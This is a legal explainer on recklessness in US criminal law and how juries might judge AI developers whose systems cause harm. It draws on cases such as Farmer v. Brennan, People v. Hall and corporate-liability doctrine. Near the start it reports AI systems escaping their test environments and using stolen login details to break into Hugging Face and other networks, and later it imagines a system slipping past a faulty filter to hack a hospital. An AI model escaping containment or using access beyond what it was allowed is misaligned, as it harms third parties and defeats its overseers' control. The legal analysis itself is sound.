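# Reckless disregard in US criminal law: why counting incidents cannot define it, and how juries would judge AI developers

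## What recklessness means in US criminal law

In US criminal law, recklessness is the mental state of a person who knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway without a good enough reason, when doing so falls far below how a law-abiding person would behave. Prosecutors mostly use it against people who did not mean to hurt anyone, such as a driver who races through a town centre or a man who fires a gun into the air at a party.

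Recklessness became an issue in AI development in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own systems, according to Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). All four companies continued developing AI. These incidents raise the question of when it becomes a crime for a company to continue if its AI system keeps escaping its controls.

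Recklessness describes a decision someone makes despite a known risk, so no number of incidents can define it. Past incidents can be evidence that the people in charge knew what might happen and roughly how likely it was. But a developer whose engineers fully expected a break-in could be reckless before the first one occurred. Even after ten break-ins, a developer might not be reckless if it had stopped each time and repaired the fault.

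Much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about intent, which is a different thing. Some legal experts thought any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, Associated Press reported, because the systems had acted on their own and nothing suggested that anyone had designed them to hack. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau needed to go after people who create such models in order to commit a crime. Those are good points about crimes that require intent. A crime of recklessness does not require it. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, came closer to recklessness when he compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who puts no lock on the cage: the owner didn't want anyone mauled, but knew what the tiger could do. (Nelson stopped short of calling the models unlocked tigers.)

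Lawmakers also use the word. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and their users liable for reckless deployment (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026). By October 1, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced legislation on criminal and civil liability for AI hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

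### Guilty minds, burdens of proof and juries

A crime generally consists of a forbidden act and a mental element that makes the act deserve punishment. Lawyers call the mental element mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, lists the recurring questions about federal crimes: whether the statute requires a mental state at all, which parts of the offence the requirement applies to, and what the requirement means.

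The Latin phrase *mens rea* once meant something like general wickedness, but its modern legal meaning is narrower. The encyclopedia entry *Mens Rea* explains that it is the state of mind that the definition of the offence requires of the defendant at the time of the offence. So what a company learned from a break-in can show what it knew before the next break-in, but not what it knew before the one it learned from.

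A few crimes, called strict liability offences, have no mental element. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, they generally involve things like explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles such things should expect regulation. At the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Under such a rule, a developer could be liable without having been reckless.

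When a crime has a mental element, the prosecution must prove both that element and the act beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts put no percentage on that standard, but it is the most demanding one in American law. In an ordinary civil suit for money, the person suing usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". If a juror thinks it about 70 percent likely that an executive knew of a danger, the juror should find in a civil suit that the executive knew, but should acquit on the same evidence in a criminal trial.

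The judge explains the law to the jurors, and they decide what happened. They have to infer the defendant's mental state from outward facts, such as the warnings the defendant received, what the defendant wrote to colleagues, and what the defendant did next. With recklessness, they must also judge whether the defendant's conduct was bad enough to condemn.

### Four mental states and one set of brakes

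For most of American history, criminal law had no consistent terms for a defendant's mental state. The common law, the rules that judges built up case by case, came to sort most crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent" crimes, as *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts. Statutes added other terms. In Hawaii the only mental state with a statutory definition was "malice", and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* calls that definition so imprecise that it is meaningless.

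In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, published the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that states could copy or adapt. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, and describe mental states with only four terms. From most to least blameworthy, these are purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The provisions on mental states have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). The U.S. Supreme Court ranked the four mental states in the same order in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 case about which crimes count as violent felonies.

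Suppose a driver with bad brakes comes down a hill and kills a pedestrian at the bottom.

If the driver saw an enemy in the road and steered at him, the driver killed purposely. Death was the aim.

Suppose instead that the brakes had failed completely, the street below was packed with market stalls, and the driver set off anyway because a delivery was late. The driver did not want to hurt anybody but was aware that hitting someone was practically certain, so if someone died, the driver would have killed them knowingly.

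In a less certain case, a mechanic told the driver that morning that the brakes might fail at any time. The driver understood the warning but drove to work to avoid paying for a taxi. The driver was reckless if a jury finds the risk serious enough and the reason for taking it poor enough.

Finally, suppose there was no mechanic. The brakes had been grinding for weeks, but it never occurred to the driver that they might fail. Any sensible person would have realised that something was wrong. If the driver's failure to notice was bad enough, it is criminal negligence.

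The pedestrian is just as dead in every version. What separates the reckless driver from the negligent one is that the reckless driver knew. (If the brakes had failed without any warning, the driver would not even have been negligent.)

Criminal negligence is also much worse than the everyday carelessness people sue each other over. New Jersey's definition, which LegalFix reproduces, expressly separates it from the standard in civil cases. There are exceptions. For example, the Hawaii State Legislature notes that it added a lesser crime of negligent homicide that requires only "simple negligence", which is essentially the civil standard.

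Three further rules in the *Model Penal Code* make recklessness more important than its third place in the ranking suggests. First, proof of a worse mental state satisfies the requirement for a lesser one, so a defendant charged with a reckless crime can't escape conviction by arguing that they acted on purpose. Second, recklessness is enough where a statute names no mental state. Third, the Code applies the mental state requirement separately to each element of the offence, an element being one of the facts that make up the crime. The driver with the mechanic's warning drove on purpose and was reckless only about hitting someone. Similarly, a developer might start a test deliberately and be reckless about whether the system under test will break into somebody else's computers. The Code's word "person" can include a corporation, so in principle the developer could be a company.

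### The definition, part by part

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code* defines recklessness in two dense sentences. They break down into four parts, and the prosecution needs all of them:

1. Awareness. The defendant consciously disregarded the risk, and so must have known of it and gone ahead.
2. Substantial risk. The chance that the harm would follow, or that some fact making the conduct criminal was true, was a serious one.
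3. Unjustifiable risk. The defendant's reasons for acting were not good enough to warrant taking it.
4. Gross deviation. To disregard a risk of that kind and size was to fall far short of how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the defendant's place.

For the fourth part, the jurors weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct, and the circumstances the defendant knew about.

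Without the third part, the definition would cover much of ordinary life. The Code's chief drafter gave the example of a surgeon who knows an operation will very probably kill the patient but performs it because they reasonably believe the patient has no safer option. The surgeon is not reckless, so no level of danger is enough by itself to make someone reckless.

The definition contains no percentage and no count of earlier accidents. The drafters knew this left the final judgment open. In a passage that the Hawaii State Legislature quotes, the chief drafter conceded that any way of stating that judgment would "beg the question in the last analysis". The jury has to look at the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. According to Hawaii's own commentary, it is impossible to state precisely which risks a person may ignore. A fixed figure would also have to treat the surgeon and the driver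 alike, though hardly anyone thinks they are.

### From endangerment to murder

Recklessness is a crime only when a statute attaches it to some conduct or result, and the penalty depends heavily on the result. The *Model Penal Code* grades reckless offences against the person by severity, as shown here with criminally negligent killing for comparison.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Grade | Ordinary maximum sentence |
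|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | The defendant recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury | Misdemeanor | 1 year |
| Negligent homicide | The defendant caused a death through criminal negligence | Third-degree felony | 5 years |
| Manslaughter | The defendant recklessly caused a death | Second-degree felony | 10 years |
| Murder by extreme indifference | The defendant recklessly caused a death, in circumstances showing extreme indifference to the value of human life | First-degree felony | Life |

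A person can commit endangerment without hurting anyone, so the driver with the mechanic's warning may be guilty of it even after reaching work without hitting anyone. The same decision becomes manslaughter if, through bad luck, a pedestrian dies.

Whether a reckless killing is manslaughter or murder depends on how bad the recklessness was. A driver who kills someone while driving to work on doubtful brakes has probably committed manslaughter, but one who kills someone while driving through a crowded playground for a bet might have committed murder. The jury again decides using the phrase about extreme indifference and its own sense of the case, with no measurement to apply.

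### No single American standard

The Code has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, and each state has its own criminal law. Many states, including New Jersey and Hawaii, follow the four definitions closely. Others kept older language or mixed the two. New York has a murder offence that combines recklessness with "depraved indifference to human life". Florida's second-degree murder statute refers to a "depraved mind". California's murder statute still contains the phrase "an abandoned and malignant heart", which the state's courts have developed into a more usable test called implied malice. Under that test, the defendant must have known that the act endangered life and consciously disregarded the danger.

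"Wanton" is the other old term still in use. It appears in many reckless driving laws, usually as "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. In Massachusetts, "wanton or reckless" conduct can support a conviction for involuntary manslaughter, even if the defendant missed a danger that any ordinary person would have seen. Under the Code, that defendant would be negligent at most.

Federal law has no general definition of recklessness. Congress writes mental states into statutes one at a time and sometimes defines them. The law on transporting hazardous materials, for instance, defines "reckless" as deliberate indifference to the consequences of one's conduct or conscious disregard of them. NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, quotes that definition and complains that federal courts do not read the word consistently, while courts in states that adopted the Code's four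 terms are more consistent. Defense lawyers have an interest in strict mental-state rules, and the association considers recklessness an inherently weak one. The leading opinion in *Borden* did use the Code's definition, however (American Law Institute, 2021).

### Where "reckless disregard" appears

Many statutes use "reckless disregard" in place of "recklessly", often as an alternative to knowledge. The federal sex trafficking law covers people who know that a victim is being forced or coerced and people who act in reckless disregard of that fact. The federal law against tampering with consumer products requires both reckless disregard of the danger to others and extreme indifference to it.

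The phrase already appears in proposed AI legislation. The GUARD Act, another of Hawley's bills, would make it a crime to develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors into sexually explicit conduct, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

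The term "reckless disregard" is also common in civil law, where its meaning varies. A public official who sues a newspaper for libel must show that it knew a story was false or published it with reckless disregard for whether it was, and courts in these cases look for evidence that the publisher actually doubted the story. The False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who overcharge it, also covers reckless disregard of the truth and does not require proof of intent to defraud. In some other civil settings, a defendant can be reckless about a risk so obvious that anyone should have known of it, even if the defendant did not. A civil verdict of "reckless disregard" against an AI developer might therefore rest on a risk that nobody at the company had noticed, and on evidence that made the claim only slightly more likely than not.

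## Awareness of the risk, and whose awareness counts in a company

Lawyers call awareness the subjective element of recklessness because it concerns what was in the defendant's mind. An objective test is based on what a reasonable person would have known, and meeting it is not normally enough for criminal recklessness.

The subjective element is hard to apply even to one person. An AI developer may have thousands of staff, and the engineer who knows that a safeguard is broken may not know about the test that depends on it.

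### Knowing the facts and drawing the conclusion

The fullest account of awareness comes from the Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a civil case. Dee Farmer, a transgender woman held in federal men's prisons, alleged that another inmate beat and raped her soon after officials placed her in the general population of an Indiana penitentiary. She sued the officials, arguing they knew that the penitentiary had a history of assaults and that she would be particularly vulnerable there.

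The justices adopted criminal law's definition of recklessness as the test for whether the officials had violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. An official violated the ban only if he or she both knew facts that pointed to a substantial risk of serious harm and concluded that the risk existed.

Suppose the driver with bad brakes heard them grinding but thought wet leaves were causing the noise. The driver knew a fact that pointed to danger but did not realize there was a danger. That is negligence at most, even if anyone else would have had the brakes checked immediately.

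But a defendant doesn't need to expect the harm. Farmer had to show only that the officials knew of a substantial risk and did nothing reasonable about it, not that they believed anyone would attack her. Newsom (2024), writing for all the judges of a federal appeals court, admitted that this test had "bedeviled" its panels for most of three decades, and confirmed that the defendant must have been reckless as criminal law defines the term.

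In *Borden*, the 2021 case about violent felonies, four justices of the Supreme Court reasoned that a driver who knowingly runs someone down has used force against that person, but a reckless driver has not aimed at anyone. Charles Borden avoided a longer sentence because of this distinction, but it would not help a developer charged with a crime of recklessness, because such a crime does not require an intended victim.

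Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him without proving that he understood how threatening they were. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The government must now prove that the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence (Smolla, 2023). A sender who is unaware of that risk is therefore not reckless, even if the lack of awareness is unreasonable. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the justices accepted that this requirement would make some prosecutions harder, but they worried that without it people would be afraid to say things the law allows.

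### Risks too obvious to miss

Civil law often does not require awareness of the risk. Under one federal statute, insurers must tell customers when a credit report has led to a worse price, and customers can recover damages from an insurer that "willfully" fails to do so. In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that "willfully" covered reckless violations as well as knowing ones. Civil recklessness included running a risk "so obvious that it should be known". The Court added in a footnote that criminal recklessness also requires the offender to know of the risk.

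Safeco won anyway. It had sent no notices to new customers because it thought a first price could not be an "increase". The justices found this reading of the law wrong but reasonable, and they refused to ask whether a company with a reasonable reading had privately believed something else. An objective test can therefore protect a company whose staff thought they were breaking the law.

The supermarket chains SuperValu and Safeway tried to use that protection when whistleblowers accused them of overcharging government health programmes. The programmes often limited payment to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to the whistleblowers, Safeway charged $10 in 94 percent of its cash sales of one cholesterol drug while reporting prices as high as $108. The chains argued that a reasonable pharmacy could have taken the phrase to mean the full retail price, whatever their own executives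 thought.

In the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the justices unanimously rejected that argument. What counts under the False Claims Act is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. An innocent explanation that its lawyers thought of afterwards does not help. (The justices left open whether the Act also covers risks that a defendant should have noticed but didn't.)

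In the opinion reproduced in the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas illustrated the point with a vague road sign that tells motorists to drive only at "reasonable speeds". If a police officer had told a motorist earlier that day that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, that motorist would have a hard time arguing later that somebody else might have thought 80 was fine.

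The same reasoning would apply to a criminal charge that depends on awareness. If a developer's engineers believed that a test was dangerous, expert testimony that a reasonable engineer might have thought it safe could not establish that they were unaware of the risk. The testimony would be more useful to engineers who say they thought the test was safe, because it would make them easier to believe.

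### Proving awareness without a confession

Few defendants admit that they knew of the risk. In *Farmer*, the Supreme Court said jurors could infer knowledge from circumstances, for example if a danger was longstanding and well documented and the official had evidently seen the information. They may even infer it from the fact that the danger was obvious, but they don't have to, because people sometimes miss obvious dangers.

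The officials in *Farmer* could defend themselves by proving that they had been unaware. A criminal defendant does not have to prove this, and the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not instruct jurors to presume a mental state.

The evidence against the supermarket chains gives an idea of what prosecutors look for:

- **Warnings.** In 2006 a company that managed drug benefits told both chains that "usual and customary" referred to their discounted prices. A warning proves little until someone shows that the defendant read it. A reply from the defendant is much better evidence.
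- **Internal messages.** SuperValu executives called their discount programme a "stealthy approach" in emails and worried about the "integrity" of the prices they reported. People tend to be franker with colleagues than with regulators, although jokes and exaggeration can look damning in court.
- **Concealment.** Safeway told employees to match Walmart's prices but not to put this in writing to stores, because the official policy was not to match. Hiding something suggests that a person thought it was wrong. It can also be ordinary commercial secrecy, and a cover-up after an accident may only show what people learned from the accident.

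The justices did not decide whether the chains had actually believed their claims were false.

A defendant's training can also matter. A finance director might not understand a log that shows a test machine contacting outside addresses, but a security engineer could hardly claim not to understand it. Similarly, a prior incident helps prove awareness only if the defendant had heard about it.

One objection to a test of actual awareness is that it rewards ignorance. A developer that measures how often its AI systems try to escape creates evidence that it knew of the risk, while one that never checks does not. Farmer's lawyers made a similar argument about prison officials, but the Court doubted that officials would have much reason to stay ignorant. The objection is weaker because officials who knew of a risk could still avoid liability by responding reasonably to it, even if the harm happened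 anyway. A developer's safety records might likewise show that it took the danger seriously and acted on it. But a developer that never looked would still have some advantage, unless it avoided looking on purpose.

### Wilful blindness

A person who deliberately avoids learning the truth may be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. Lawyers call such avoidance wilful blindness. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to design a fryer for the American market. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied nearly everything except the cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer.

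Although the case was civil, the justices took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law. They required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. They thought Pentalpha had done both.

Recklessness requires less than wilful blindness does. A reckless person need not think the harm highly probable or do anything to avoid learning more. The Court set stricter requirements for wilful blindness because the law treats it as a substitute for actual knowledge.

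Prosecutors therefore rarely need the doctrine of wilful blindness to prove recklessness. An executive who thinks an AI system will very probably break out already knows of a substantial risk. The doctrine is more useful when a statute requires knowledge, or when a defendant claims to have known too little to be reckless.

*Farmer* includes an example of the second situation. A prison official knows that some diseases are communicable and that staff are giving every prisoner a flu shot with the same needle. He refuses to listen to a subordinate who he strongly suspects is coming to explain the danger. The Supreme Court said that such an official could not escape liability by claiming ignorance.

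In an AI company, the equivalent might be an executive who suspects that a system is connecting to outside computers and tells the staff to stop recording the connections. An executive who never thought of recording them would be negligent at most.

### How specific the awareness must be

Everyone at an AI company has heard that AI could be dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A prosecutor might offer it to a jury as proof that these executives knew the risks.

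General knowledge of past incidents would, on its own, prove very little about recklessness in a particular break-in. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the relevant risk is that the defendant's own conduct will cause the harm in the charge. Most drivers know that road accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but that doesn't make them reckless each time they drive to work. A mechanic's warning to a driver matters because it concerns the brakes on that driver's car.

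The awareness doesn't have to be very detailed, though. In *Farmer*, the Court mentioned a prison where rape was so common that some inmates spent the night clinging to the bars nearest the guards. Officials who knew that could not defend themselves by saying they hadn't known who would attack whom.

For a charge over an AI break-in, it should be enough that the defendant knew a particular system might get into other people's computers under the conditions of the test. The defendant would not need to know which company the system would attack or whose password it would steal. A harder case would be an engineer who knew that an older system had escaped from a different test through a flaw the company had since repaired. Jurors would have to decide whether the engineer realised that the new test was also risky.

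The engineer might also have honestly believed that the repair had removed the danger. In *Farmer*, officials who knew the facts could avoid liability if they believed, even unsoundly, that the risk was insubstantial. Jurors could still reject the engineer's account, especially if colleagues had said at the time that the repair did not work.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, predicts that prosecutors will need much stronger evidence against AI developers. Its example is a developer that receives repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and chooses not to adopt feasible safeguards. The guide draws partly on a California case in which a woman ignored many warnings about her dogs before they killed a neighbour. The facts in the developer example would strengthen a prosecution, but neither the Code nor *Farmer* requires repeated warnings or imminent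 harm, and a single clear warning could be enough to prove awareness.

### When the defendant is a company

A company has no mind, so the law needs a rule for whose awareness counts. The justices in *Farmer* noted the "considerable conceptual difficulty" of looking for a government body's state of mind.

Federal courts usually solve it with a doctrine called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". In *New York Central*, a 1909 case about a railroad that paid illegal rebates to favoured customers, the Supreme Court held that a company could be guilty of a crime committed by its employee. As Just Security explains, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. (Whether an AI system could count as an employee is a separate question.)

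The employee need not be senior and may even have disobeyed instructions. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier, against company policy. Under this doctrine, one engineer who knowingly runs a dangerous test to meet a company deadline could make the company criminally reckless.

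The *Model Penal Code* is more cautious about serious crimes, generally requiring that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. A chief executive clearly qualifies, a junior engineer does not, and the head of a safety team who has the power to stop a launch could be argued either way.

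Under the Code, a company can be convicted of a regulatory offence that the legislature plainly meant to apply to companies based on the act of any employee acting for it within the scope of the job. The company usually has a defence if it shows that the senior manager responsible used due diligence to prevent the offence. States vary in how far they follow these rules, so the same engineer's awareness may be enough to convict a company in one court but not in another.

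### Adding up what employees know

Both rules become difficult to apply when no single employee knows enough to see the danger.

Suppose a developer tests how well a new AI system can hack, using machines that a filter cuts off from the internet. An engineer discovers the filter sometimes fails after a restart and puts it on the following month's repair list. She doesn't know a hacking test is about to run on those machines. A manager on another team, who thinks the filter works, schedules the test for Friday and orders a restart on Thursday night. The AI system gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital's computers.

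The engineer knew about the fault, and the manager knew about the launch. Anyone who knew about both would have seen the danger, but nobody knew about both. The engineer and the manager may each have been careless, perhaps badly so, but neither consciously disregarded the risk of a break-in.

A prosecutor might argue that the company knew everything its employees knew between them. This theory, called collective knowledge, comes mainly from *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer withdrew more than that 31 times by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rules and others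 knew the rest, the bank knew all of them.

The appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide their work and knowledge into small pieces, so the pieces together make up what the company knows. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself from prosecution by making sure no employee ever had all the pieces.

Later courts have been less willing to combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this "collective knowledge" theory in a civil False Claims Act case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. The court thought the theory would make companies liable for a loose kind of knowledge that the Act did not cover.

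Massachusetts' highest court rejected it the same year in a criminal case about recklessness. A nursing home resident died after she went out the front door in her wheelchair and fell down the steps. Staff had mistakenly dropped the order for her security bracelet from her treatment sheet. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the home, Life Care Centers of America, with manslaughter and tried to prove its guilt by combining what several employees had known and done. The court held that the company could not be guilty unless at least one employee had individually been wanton or reckless.

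The Massachusetts court has the better argument where the crime is recklessness. Under *Farmer*, awareness requires someone to know the facts and also conclude that there is a risk. Adding up what different employees know makes some sense for facts, such as the size of a withdrawal and the rule for reporting it, but in the hacking test nobody concluded that there was a risk or decided to go ahead despite it. Even in *Bank of New England*, the court did not treat the employees' combined knowledge as proof that the bank had acted wilfully, and looked instead for evidence such as flagrant indifference to the reporting rules.

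Small changes to the example would produce different results. The table assumes that prosecutors can prove everything else the offence requires.

| What happened before the test | Company guilty under respondeat superior? | Under the Code's rule for serious crimes? | With collective knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew about both the fault and the launch | No | No | Possibly |
| The engineer learned about the launch and started the test herself | Yes | No, unless senior management recklessly tolerated it | Yes |
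| The manager read the engineer's warning and went ahead | Yes | Yes, if he was senior enough | Yes |

The manager's own conduct might also be evidence that he was aware of the risk. Suppose he had told engineers to stop sending him fault reports before launches because the reports caused delays. Jurors could infer that he suspected serious faults and preferred not to hear about them, and he could then be reckless even if he had never heard of the filter.

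### When an executive is personally exposed

Respondeat superior passes an employee's guilt to the company but not to its chief executive. To convict an executive of a crime of recklessness, prosecutors must normally prove that the executive personally knew of the risk and either took part in the decision to run it or failed to act despite a legal duty.

The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows courts to convict executives of certain offences because of their position. It began with Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below strength. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, though nobody had shown that he knew about the defects. The food and drug law did not require proof of a guilty mind, and he had a "responsible share" in the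 business that broke it.

The Court went further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. The justices held that executives could be guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and they failed to do so. Executives who were powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

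Park's punishment was a fine of $250, but executives can go to prison under the doctrine. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran an Iowa egg company, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Investigators had found no evidence that either knew the eggs were contaminated when the company sold them. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

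Courts have mostly confined the responsible corporate officer doctrine to laws that protect public health and safety, such as those on food, drugs and pollution. The doctrine cannot replace proof of awareness when a crime requires recklessness. If Congress wanted to hold AI executives criminally liable for break-ins they knew nothing about, it would probably have to pass a statute that says so.

*Park* is still useful to prosecutors who have to prove awareness. Park testified that he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted, and the prosecution responded with evidence that federal officials had warned him about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970. The Supreme Court allowed that evidence because it showed Park had reason to know he couldn't rely on his system of delegation. Similarly, an AI executive might have read that an earlier break-in happened because engineers'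 warnings never reached the people running the tests. If the executive didn't change how warnings were passed on and approved another dangerous test, a jury could find that the executive knew of the risk, even if the executive hadn't heard of the particular fault that let the next system out.

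## How large and how justified the risk must be

The *Model Penal Code* gives no figure for how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as "substantial". A Colorado court once tried to set one in a case about a skier.

### A collision at Vail

On April 20, 1997, a lift operator named Nathan Hall finished his shift on Vail mountain and skied toward the base. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), witnesses saw him going straight down a steep, bumpy slope with his weight back, his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. One witness, an expert skier, put Hall's speed at about three times his own. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit another skier, Allen Cobb, hard enough to break Cobb's skull where the bone is thickest, and Cobb died.

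Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. Hall was not drunk, the slopes were not crowded, and a detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other deaths from skier collisions on the mountain. Judge David Lass dismissed the charge. He wrote that death was clearly possible, but he did not find "a substantial risk of death in the event of collision", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Is careening down the slope a crime?* reported.

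The prosecution appealed to the district court and lost again. That court held that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", a standard that skiing too fast for the conditions clearly doesn't meet.

The state's Supreme Court rejected this test and sent Hall to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial at odds well below 50 percent if the possible harm is grave enough. The court gave the example of a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. Conversely, a fairly high chance of very minor harm probably isn't a substantial risk.

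The justices were right, because even very dangerous drivers usually get home without killing anyone. The lower court's test would have excluded most reckless killings from manslaughter. It would have left mainly cases where people thought their victim would probably die, which is close to killing knowingly.

The justices also insisted on describing the conduct precisely. Two deaths in eleven years measure how dangerous skiing at Vail is in general, not how dangerous it is to ski as Hall did. Driving a truck is usually safe, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway is not. Similarly, an AI developer could not prove that a test was safe by pointing to a thousand uneventful tests if only this one ran with a broken filter.

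On justification, the justices noted that Hall's speed served no purpose except his own enjoyment. They conceded that the chance of his killing someone was "probably slight" but still thought a reasonable person could find him reckless, which was enough to send him to trial but not to convict him.

The jury acquitted Hall of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, Judge Vout wrote in a second *People v. Hall* (2002), which upheld the conviction. His sentence was 90 days in jail and three years' probation, and he had to pay Cobb's family $18,000. Hall was the first skier an American court had convicted of killing someone in a collision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

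Jurors don't have to explain themselves, but this verdict has a natural explanation. In Colorado the same risk is enough for both crimes, and they differ in whether the defendant was aware of it. The jurors apparently thought that Hall's skiing was dangerous, unjustified and far below the proper standard, but were not sure he had realised that it might kill someone. (They may also simply have compromised.)

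### Three pulls of a trigger

Courts occasionally mention a percentage. In February 1945 in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, James Malone, aged 17, had a revolver with five chambers, and his friend William Long, aged 13, had taken a cartridge from his father's room. Malone suggested a game of "Russian Poker", and Long told him to go ahead. Malone put the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the bullet, and Long died two days later.

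A jury convicted Malone of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946) and described the consequences of his act as "at least sixty per cent certain".

If the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the five chambers and the cylinder advanced one chamber with each pull, Malone's three pulls had a 60 percent chance of firing it, because they reached three of the five chambers. If he had spun the cylinder before every pull, the chance of surviving all three would have been 4/5 × 4/5 × 4/5, or about 51 percent, leaving about a 49 percent chance of a shot. Either way, the total risk grows with each pull, as it can when a developer repeats a dangerous test.

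However, Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. If he believed that, he thought the chance of its firing was close to zero. Under the Code's definition of recklessness, the jurors would have had to decide whether he realised that he might be wrong. The Pennsylvania court instead applied an older test and found malice in his "callous disregard" for what was likely to happen.

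The court mentioned the 60 percent figure as a comment on the evidence and did not make it a minimum. If Malone had pulled the trigger only once, the same arithmetic would have given 20 percent, which is still higher than the one-in-six risk the Colorado justices later called substantial.

### Weighing the risk against the reasons

Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, describes a sliding scale on which a less likely harm has to be more serious before the risk becomes criminal. The benefits to society also matter, so dynamiting may be justified to build a hospital, while the same blast might not be justified to entertain an explosives club.

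As a rough inequality, a risk is unjustifiable when:

probability × severity > the smaller of (the benefit of the act) and (the cost of making it safe)

The left side is the average harm to expect, and the right side is what a person must give up to avoid it. The person can either skip the act and lose its benefit, or take precautions, which require time or money. A sensible person would choose the option that means giving up less. If a precaution would remove only part of the risk, its burden should be weighed against only the expected harm it would prevent.

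Judge Learned Hand announced a similar formula for civil negligence in 1947. *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons's review of a book on criminal responsibility, gives a version in which people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of that injury.

Courts do not compute this inequality in recklessness cases. No judge in *Hall* estimated the probability that Hall would kill someone or put a value on his enjoyment, and the Code does not require jurors to calculate anything. The inequality is useful only for seeing which facts matter and whether they count for or against recklessness.

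Playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver is clearly an unjustifiable risk. The chance of death is one in six, so the expected harm is about 0.17 deaths. The benefit is a moment's excitement, and the player could easily make the gun safe by taking the bullet out.

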